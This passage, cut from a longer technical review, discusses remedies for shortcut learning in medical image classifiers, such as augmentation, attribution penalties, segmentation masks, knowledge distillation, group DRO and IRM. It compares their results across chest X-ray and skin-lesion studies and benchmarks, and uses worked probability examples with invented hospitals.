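This equalizes brightness and contrast but doesn't change the correlation between neighbouring pixels, so differences in texture remain. Histogram equalization goes further and gives every image roughly the same distribution of brightness, but it also leaves much of the texture intact. In the lung nodule study, models that used only this step did not generalize to external images at all.

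*Augmentation* leaves the differences between scanners in the images but makes them uninformative. If the developer gives every training image a random contrast, regardless of diagnosis, contrast no longer predicts the label. This works only if the random changes are at least as large as the real differences, and only for the properties the developer chose to vary.

In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) tested several general-purpose augmentations against artefacts they had added to the images. They used 2,914 CheXpert images for detecting pneumothorax and 1,120 ISIC images for detecting malignant skin lesions. The artefact was either faint noise over the whole image or a small square, in a fixed or varying position. In the hardest version, every diseased training image had the artefact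 and no healthy one did. In the test set, it was equally common in both classes.

The table shows the gap between the share of diseased cases the network found in images with the artefact and the share it found in images without it, first for CheXpert and then for ISIC. A gap of 1 means the network found all the diseased cases with the artefact and none of those without it. *CutOut* blanks out random regions of an image, and *CutMix* replaces them with pieces of other training images and mixes the labels in proportion to the area each image covers.

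| Training | Noise | Fixed square | Moving square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.78 | 0.99 / 0.84 |
| Rotations and flips | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.16 | 0.98 / 0.52 |
| CutOut | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.45 | 0.83 / 0.28 |
| CutMix | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.36 | 0.13 / 0.12 |
| Ordinary, no artefact in the training data | 0.13 / 0.41 | 0.02 / 0.06 | 0.02 / 0.05 |

CutMix worked fairly well against the moving square but not at all against noise, probably because of how it mixes images. A piece cut from a diseased image usually doesn't contain the small square, but the label still shifts towards disease, so the square becomes a less reliable cue. In contrast, every piece of a noisy image contains noise. If 30% of the mixed image comes from a diseased patient, 30% of it is noisy and the label is 30% diseased, so the noise predicts the label as well as before.

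The last row shows that the gap measures more than shortcuts, because noise also disturbed networks that had never seen it in training, especially on the skin images.

### Penalizing the wrong explanation

A developer can also leave the artefact in the image and penalize the network for using it. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, split a network's score into the contribution β of a marked region and the contribution of everything else. They do this layer by layer as the image passes through the network. Training then solves

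minimize Σ ℓ(pᵢ, yᵢ) + λ · Σ |β(xᵢ, S) − t|

where S is the marked region in image i and t is the contribution it should have, which is zero for a coloured patch. As before, λ sets how strict the penalty is.

A program marked the patches automatically by dividing each photograph into segments and selecting those whose colour differed clearly from typical white skin. On darker skin, the same rule might select the skin itself. The table gives the results on test images without patches, averaged over three runs.

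| Training | AUROC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Penalty on the patches | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Older penalty, based on gradients | 0.75 | 0.46 |

The gain is small, and leaving out the patched images achieved about half of it. The older method may have done badly partly because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to train it in small batches. The experiment also lacks the most important test, which is on cancers with a patch, because the dataset contains none. Pasting patches onto cancers revealed a severe problem in Nauta's classifier, which had much the same design as the ordinary network here.

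Other results also suggest that controlling where a model looks does not guarantee that it will generalize. *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization* (2022) found that, on medical images, methods that make models focus only on abnormal regions did no better than ordinary training. *Towards Robust Classification Model* cites work by Viviano and colleagues on two large medical datasets, in which controlling the attribution maps did little to improve generalization. One reason may be that attribution maps, as described earlier, show where a model looks but not what it uses there.

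### Showing the model where the disease is

Clinicians can mark the disease instead of the artefact, so nobody needs to know what the artefact is. *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* (Saab, Hooper and colleagues, 2022) compared three kinds of label: a yes or no for the whole image, a box around the abnormality, and a mask that traces its outline. With a mask, the network has to label each pixel, and most of the drain's pixels are labelled negative, so responding to the drain lowers its accuracy.

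The pneumothorax data were 12,047 X-rays, 2,669 of which showed the condition. The skin lesion data were ISIC images, split so that the correlations with seven artefacts, including rulers and ink, were reversed in the test set. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Label used in training | Pneumothorax, all cases | Pneumothorax, misaligned cases | Melanoma, reversed correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.909 | 0.455 | 0.359 |
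| Box | 0.924 | 0.720 | 0.305 |
| Mask | 0.933 | 0.820 | 0.727 |

Masks nearly doubled the AUROC on misaligned cases, and overall performance rose slightly, whereas most remedies lower it. Some of the remaining gap may come from the drains, because the tip of a drain can lie inside the pneumothorax and help the model locate it. Treated pneumothoraces may also be larger and easier to trace.

In the melanoma images, where artefacts can overlap the lesion, boxes did not help, probably because they covered about 50% more of the image than masks did and included more of the artefacts. Even with masks, the network depended most on hair, gel bubbles and rulers, which often lie across the lesion, and least on dark corners, which rarely do.

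Saab and colleagues estimate the cost of labelling from the number of clicks. A yes-or-no label takes one click, a box two and a mask about 45. At one second per click and $100 an hour, labelling 10,000 diseased images with boxes costs an extra $280, and with masks an extra $12,200. This assumes the clinician has already found the abnormality. A smaller number of masks also helps, since 300 masks of diseased cases raised the misaligned AUROC by about 0.20. In *A case for reframing automated medical image classification as segmentation*, Hooper, Chen and colleagues argue that training segmentation networks has since become much cheaper. For a single disease with a visible outline, the price seems modest for the gain. But masks don't help when nobody can point to the diagnosis in the image, as with a mutation in a pathology slide.

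### Learning from a teacher that never saw the artefact

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh developed their own remedy for the planted artefacts, which does not require anybody to mark a region. It uses *knowledge distillation*, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher:

1. Set aside 20% of the training data, free of the artefact, and train the teacher on it.
2. Freeze the teacher and attach a small classifier to each of several intermediate layers, trained to predict the diagnosis from that layer.
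3. Attach similar classifiers to the student and train the student on the other 80%, which contains the artefact. Its error is the sum of the usual cross-entropy and the differences between its predictions and the teacher's, both at these layers and at the final output.
4. After each pass through the data, refit the student's small classifiers.

If a square makes the student confident that there is a pneumothorax, while the teacher relies only on the lung and is uncertain, the difference between their predictions adds to the student's error. The comparison has to start early in the network because some shortcuts take effect there. Boland and colleagues found that planted noise made ordinary networks overconfident in the very first layers, while squares did so only in later ones.

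These are the CheXpert results when the artefact matched the diagnosis perfectly. The external images come from MIMIC-CXR.

| Measure and training | Noise | Fixed square | Moving square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, teacher guides the output only | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Gap, teacher also guides five layers | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| External AUROC, ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| External AUROC, teacher guides five layers | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

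The students matched a network trained on data without any artefact, which had an external AUROC of 0.74. On the skin images, the gap was below 0.08 for all three artefacts, including noise. The method also narrowed but did not close the gap on synthetic brain scans in which a subtle change of shape matched the diagnosis in 65% of cases.

The comparison with augmentation is not quite fair, because the student benefits from several hundred clean X-rays that the other methods lacked. The main tables also do not report the teacher's performance alone, so it is unclear how much the student learned from the biased data. With full correlation, those data contain no misaligned cases, and the teacher may have supplied most of what the student learned about the disease. A developer with the same clean images could also use them to refit the last layer.

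Distillation is the only one of these methods that worked against a cue spread over the whole image, and the evidence for that comes from one kind of planted noise. The others need the artefact to be in a separate area from the disease, or need somebody to have thought of standardizing or varying the property involved. Distillation needs a collection free of the artefact, and somebody has to make sure of that. When a moving square remained in 15% of the teacher's diseased images, the student was hardly affected, but with noise or a fixed square, 5% was enough to make it noticeably worse. Boland and colleagues advise curators to remove the most easily identified artefacts first, such as drains and hospital logos. A network can easily identify noise, but a curator may not see it.

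## Whether a remedy still works at a new hospital or against an unknown shortcut

Most of the successful remedies come from experiments with a single shortcut, which the researchers knew about and had labelled in every case. In the benchmark by Müller and Berens, for instance, each dataset had one labelled attribute. A hospital that buys a model can rarely count on any of these conditions, and its patients and equipment differ from those the developer used to test the remedy.

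### Corrections made at one hospital

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* examines whether a correction made with one hospital's data holds elsewhere. The researchers trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a chest X-ray collection from Boston, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four patient attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. The methods included ordinary training, rebalancing and adversarial censoring. The researchers then tested the networks on five other chest X-ray collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They also trained networks on skin and eye images but did not test those on external data.

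The main measure was the gap between two groups of patients in the share of diseased people a network misses. A network that uses age as a shortcut tends to miss more cases in the age group where the disease is rarer. When detecting an enlarged heart, ordinary networks had a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. On the Boston data, several remedies, including adversarial censoring, could close this gap with little loss of AUROC.

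The networks with the highest AUROC in Boston usually had the highest AUROC elsewhere, but their gaps carried over less reliably. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the researchers correlated the networks' gaps in Boston with their gaps on the external data. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race. It was below 0.5 in half of the combinations, and negative in five of those, so a small gap in Boston was often a poor or even misleading guide to the gap elsewhere.

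A simple identity explains how this can happen:

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + change in group 1's error − change in group 2's error

Correcting a model at its original hospital reduces only the gap in error rates between patient groups at that hospital. A new gap can still open when the model is used elsewhere. One network, trained on CheXpert to recognize X-rays without any disease, wrongly labelled ill men and ill women as healthy about equally often. On MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points.

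The researchers also compared eight rules for choosing a network using only data from the training hospital. After excluding networks with a clearly lower AUROC than the best ordinary one, they compared each rule's choice with the network that had the smallest external gap, across 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the network whose representation contained the least information about the attribute, as measured by a probe, worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the training hospital. Adversarial censoring also led to smaller external gaps, on average, than the other training methods.

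This is consistent with the earlier point that a probe cannot show whether a model uses an attribute. A network that does not encode age can't use it at any hospital, whereas a small gap at the original hospital may come from errors that happen to cancel out there. The size of the advantage deserves more attention than its statistical significance, because the published p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, are far smaller than 42 comparisons could produce and probably reflect the 1,000 random resamples that the researchers drew. They tested the rule for age, sex and race, but not for drains or scanners.

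### How more data can create a correlation

When a model performs poorly at a new hospital, adding that hospital's images to the training data does not always help. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this with four X-ray collections: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH's X-rays and PadChest, which is Spanish. They trained a DenseNet-121 on one collection, then on that one and a second, and tested both versions on images from both sources. Nine labels, such as pneumonia, and 12 ways of adding one collection to another gave 108 comparisons. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among four groups, which were the diseased and the healthy patients at each hospital. In 47 comparisons (43%), the network trained on both hospitals did worse than the one trained on a single hospital.

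The extra images had introduced a new correlation between hospital and pneumonia, as pooling does whenever a disease is more common at one hospital than at the other. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the MIMIC-CXR images, which come from Boston, and 1.3% of the NIH images. In the combined data, an image with a mark of the Boston equipment therefore has about 5.5 times the odds of pneumonia of an NIH image. Such marks are easy for a network to detect, and one network identified which of four collections an X-ray came from 73% of the time, using a patch of 8 by 8 pixels at its centre.

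Compton and colleagues looked for signs that the networks used this cue. In 37 of the 47 comparisons, accuracy rose on the cases that the rule "disease if the image comes from the hospital with more disease" gets right (the aligned cases) and fell on those it gets wrong (the misaligned cases). If the networks had only made better use of the lungs, accuracy should not have fallen in either group. Adding a hospital also tended to do more harm when that hospital had less disease than the first.

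Part of the decline may simply come from using a fixed cut-off. Median worst-group accuracy was only 16% for pneumonia, so the networks typically failed on most patients in at least one group, probably a diseased one. Adding a hospital where the disease is rare lowers the network's scores in general, so it finds fewer cases at the same cut-off, whether or not it recognizes the hospital. Because AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, this also helps to reconcile the result with the study by Zech and colleagues, in which the network trained on two hospitals had the highest AUROC at a third.

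The researchers rebalanced the data by deleting healthy images from the hospital with less disease until the disease was equally common at both. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 combinations where adding the second hospital had been harmful, but training on both hospitals then beat training on one in only 33 of those. In the other 61 comparisons, where the second hospital had already been useful, rebalancing made 26 results worse, probably because it discarded data.

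In theory, too, balanced data may not be enough. Suppose either disease or hospital A's scanner can make an X-ray hazy, and the image doesn't fully reveal which scanner took it. The best estimate of disease then depends on how many of the training images came from hospital A, even if the disease is equally common at both hospitals. At a third hospital with different scanners, that estimate is wrong. Compton and colleagues see a hint of this in their results for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Rebalancing failed most often for this label, and the network's representation identified the hospital less reliably than for other labels (93% compared with 99%).

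### When removing an attribute pays

Whether to remove an attribute depends on where the model will be used, as an example with two invented hospitals shows. At each hospital, half the patients have pneumonia, and signs in the lung indicate the correct diagnosis for 80% of all patients, whichever machine takes the X-ray. At hospital A, where the model is trained, staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, so the presence or absence of that machine's marks on the image indicates the correct diagnosis for 90% of patients. At hospital B, the choice of machine is unrelated to pneumonia, so the marks indicate the correct diagnosis for only 50%.

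In hospital A's data, the prior odds of disease are 9 with a portable machine and 1/9 with any other. The lung's appearance multiplies these odds by 4 or by 1/4. Because 9 is larger than 4, the type of machine alone determines every decision at a probability cut-off of 0.5.

| | Accuracy using the marks | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (marks right in 90%) | 90% | 80% |
| Hospital B (marks right in 50%) | 50% | 80% |

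Removing the marks costs 10 percentage points at hospital A and gains 30 at hospital B. If a fraction u of the model's future patients come from hospital A, keeping the marks is better only when

0.9 · u + 0.5 · (1 − u) > 0.8

that is, when u is above 75%. A model that will never leave hospital A should keep them, provided that the hospital goes on using its machines in the same way.

The strength of the correlation matters too. If the marks had been right for only 70% of hospital A's patients, the prior odds would have been 2.3. The evidence from the lung would always have outweighed those odds, so removing the marks would have changed the scores but no decisions at either hospital. Real models fall between these extremes because lungs range from obviously diseased to unreadable. Janizek and colleagues found a milder trade-off of this kind between two institutions when they censored the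 X-ray view.

A hospital can sometimes avoid the choice. Kina and Petersen's recalibration formula converts a score from one prevalence to another, so hospital B could convert each patient's score to the prevalence among its own patients imaged with the same type of machine. In this example, that would divide the odds by 9 for patients with a portable X-ray and multiply them by 9 for the others. Accuracy would then be 80% at hospital B and still 90% at hospital A. But hospital B would need to record which machine was used for every patient and have enough local diagnoses to estimate the two prevalences.

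### Remedies for missing labels

The calculation requires knowing which machine took each X-ray. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* points out that hospitals collect and label such information inconsistently, so tracking every possible shortcut is impractical. Three well-known training methods differ mainly in how much of this information they need.

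*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO), which appeared earlier as a comparison for DFR, needs the most, because every training case must have a label for the attribute. It replaces the average error with the error of the worst group:

minimize max over groups g of (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(pᵢ, yᵢ), summed over the cases in g

Ordinary reweighting sets the weights before training according to group size, whereas group DRO adjusts them during training and can give extra weight to a large group if its cases are hard.

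*Just train twice* needs no attribute labels in training. It trains a first network normally, then trains a second on the same data with extra weight on the cases the first got wrong. This assumes that a network relying on a shortcut fails mainly on misaligned cases. In the invented archive of 1,000 X-rays, the drain rule's 30 errors are exactly the misaligned cases. Counting each of them 19 times makes pneumothorax equally common with and without a drain, at about 30%. Counting them 50 times reverses the correlation, with pneumothorax in 14% of drained patients and 53% of the others. The weight therefore needs careful tuning, best done on cases with known attributes. The first network's errors may also include blurred or mislabelled films, which then get extra weight.

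*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) requires only a record of which *environment*, such as a hospital, each case came from. It trains the network to find a representation for which the same last layer is best in every environment. If a drain multiplies the odds of pneumothorax by 9 at one hospital and by 2 at another, no single weight for the drain is best at both, so IRM should discourage the network from representing it. But if doctors at all the training hospitals use drains in the same way, IRM won't discourage the network from representing them.

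### Results on medical data

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared 11 methods on ten collections of medical images, including X-rays, brain scans and skin photographs. The attributes were age, sex, race and skin type. The methods included group DRO, rebalancing and several kinds of adversarial censoring, but not Just Train Twice or IRM. The study trained more than 7,000 models and found none of the methods significantly better than ordinary training, whether the test data came from the same source as the training data or from a different one.

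This result does not show that the remedies have no effect. With 11 methods and about 20 combinations of dataset and attribute, the study's statistical test can detect only differences of about three places or more in average rank. Its main measure, the AUROC within each group of patients, also misses shortcuts that recalibration corrects, because shifting all of a group's scores leaves the ranking of patients within it unchanged. Many of the datasets may also contain no strong shortcut to remove.

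*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 methods on 12 datasets, four of them medical, and measured worst-group accuracy, which does respond to such shifts. The table shows the results when the attribute was unknown in both the training and the validation data. The tasks were to detect any disease on the MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert X-rays and to predict death from clinical notes. The fourth medical dataset, CXRMultisite, also contains chest X-rays and is the only one of the four that the paper lists as having a spurious correlation.

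| Method | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | Clinical notes | CXRMultisite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.6% | 41.7% | 80.4% | 50.1% |
| Group DRO | 67.4% | 74.7% | 83.7% | 59.2% |
| Just train twice | 64.9% | 60.4% | 83.8% | 57.9% |
| Reweighting | 67.0% | 73.7% | 84.0% | 61.4% |
| DFR | 67.1% | 75.8% | 80.2% | 60.8% |

The large gains on CheXpert probably come from correcting class imbalance, since the dataset has far more of one class than the other. Without attribute labels, group DRO, reweighting and DFR can only use the diagnoses as groups, so they balance diseased against healthy patients and leave any correlation with an attribute in place. On CXRMultisite, where that correlation is strong, the best of these methods still misclassified nearly 40% of the worst group. On MIMIC-CXR, none of them helped. The table has no row for IRM, presumably because it has no environments to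 compare when the attribute is unknown.

Yang and colleagues report that group labels in the training data improved group DRO considerably but made no difference to ordinary training or just train twice, which do not use them. A later benchmark, *FairMedFM* (2024), extends such comparisons to 20 foundation models and 17 medical datasets, because few studies had looked at fairness in these models.

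### Choosing a model without group labels

Methods that train without attribute labels usually still need them to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. Both benchmarks found that this choice matters a great deal. In *MEDFAIR*, no special training method achieved as much as choosing among ordinary networks by their worst group's performance instead of their overall performance. Selecting networks this way significantly improved the worst group's AUROC without significantly reducing overall AUROC.

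Yang and colleagues tested several rules that a developer without group labels could use to decide when to stop training. The table shows how many percentage points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with an ideal rule that always stops where worst-group accuracy on the test set is highest.

| Choose the model with the highest | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | Clinical notes | Average of six datasets |
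|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the worse of the two classes | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Overall AUROC | 10.4 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 30.9 | 5.1 | 19.9 | 15.0 |

The first rule requires only the diagnoses, and it comes close to the ideal. But none of the three medical datasets in this comparison has a strong shortcut. The rule lost the most, 5 points, on the CelebA photographs, where hair colour correlates with gender. It can also fail in the invented archive, where the drain rule's accuracy in the worse class is 80%. The first rule would select the drain rule over a model that reads the lung and finds 75% of pneumothoraces, with or without a drain, although the drain rule misses every untreated patient. If the shortcut is known, a few dozen labelled misaligned cases would be enough to expose this failure.

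On CheXpert and other datasets, Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of their positive results were wrong in the class where precision was lowest. A hospital that chooses a model by its worst-group accuracy may therefore have to accept more false alarms.

### More than one shortcut

Li and colleagues (2023) showed on natural images that suppressing one cue can make a network rely more on another. The prior odds may explain why. Suppose that half the patients have a pneumothorax, and that a drain and the marks of a portable machine each point to the right diagnosis in 80% of cases. The two cues usually occur together because the sickest patients get both. Both are right in 75% of cases, both are wrong in 15%, and only one is right in the remaining 10%.

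If both cues point to disease, the odds of disease are 0.75 / 0.15 = 5. If they disagree, the odds are 1. As long as the model can see the drain, changing the portable marks from "healthy" to "diseased" multiplies the odds by 5. If a remedy removes the drain, the marks alone give odds of 4 or 1/4, so the same change multiplies the odds by 16. The model then relies much more on the portable machine, because it uses the marks for information it used to get from the drain. If the drain and the marks were independent among patients with the same diagnosis, the factor would be 16 whether or not the model could see the drain.

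A developer who tests the repaired model only for reliance on drains would conclude that the repair had fully worked. Hill and colleagues had the same problem with their knee X-rays. Rebalancing on both attributes would work in the pneumothorax example, but only if the developer had thought of the second one. There are many possible shortcuts to consider, such as the heart monitor cables that models for atelectasis can use.

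Remedies that do not target a particular cue have an advantage here. For instance, the lesion masks that Saab and colleagues used improved melanoma detection in a test that reversed the correlations of seven artefacts at once. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* also tests its teacher on training data with several artefacts at once. The teacher's own data must be free of all of them, which is harder to ensure as the number of artefacts grows.

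Zong and colleagues suspect that many of the disappointing results in their benchmark have mixed causes. Real datasets combine unequal group sizes, wrong labels, different equipment and spurious correlations, but each remedy addresses only one of these problems. SWAD, the method that ranked highest in their tests, addresses none of them specifically. It averages the network's weights over many training steps, which tends to make the resulting network less sensitive to small changes. Its lead over ordinary training was not statistically significant, and it sometimes widened the gap between groups while improving results for all of them.
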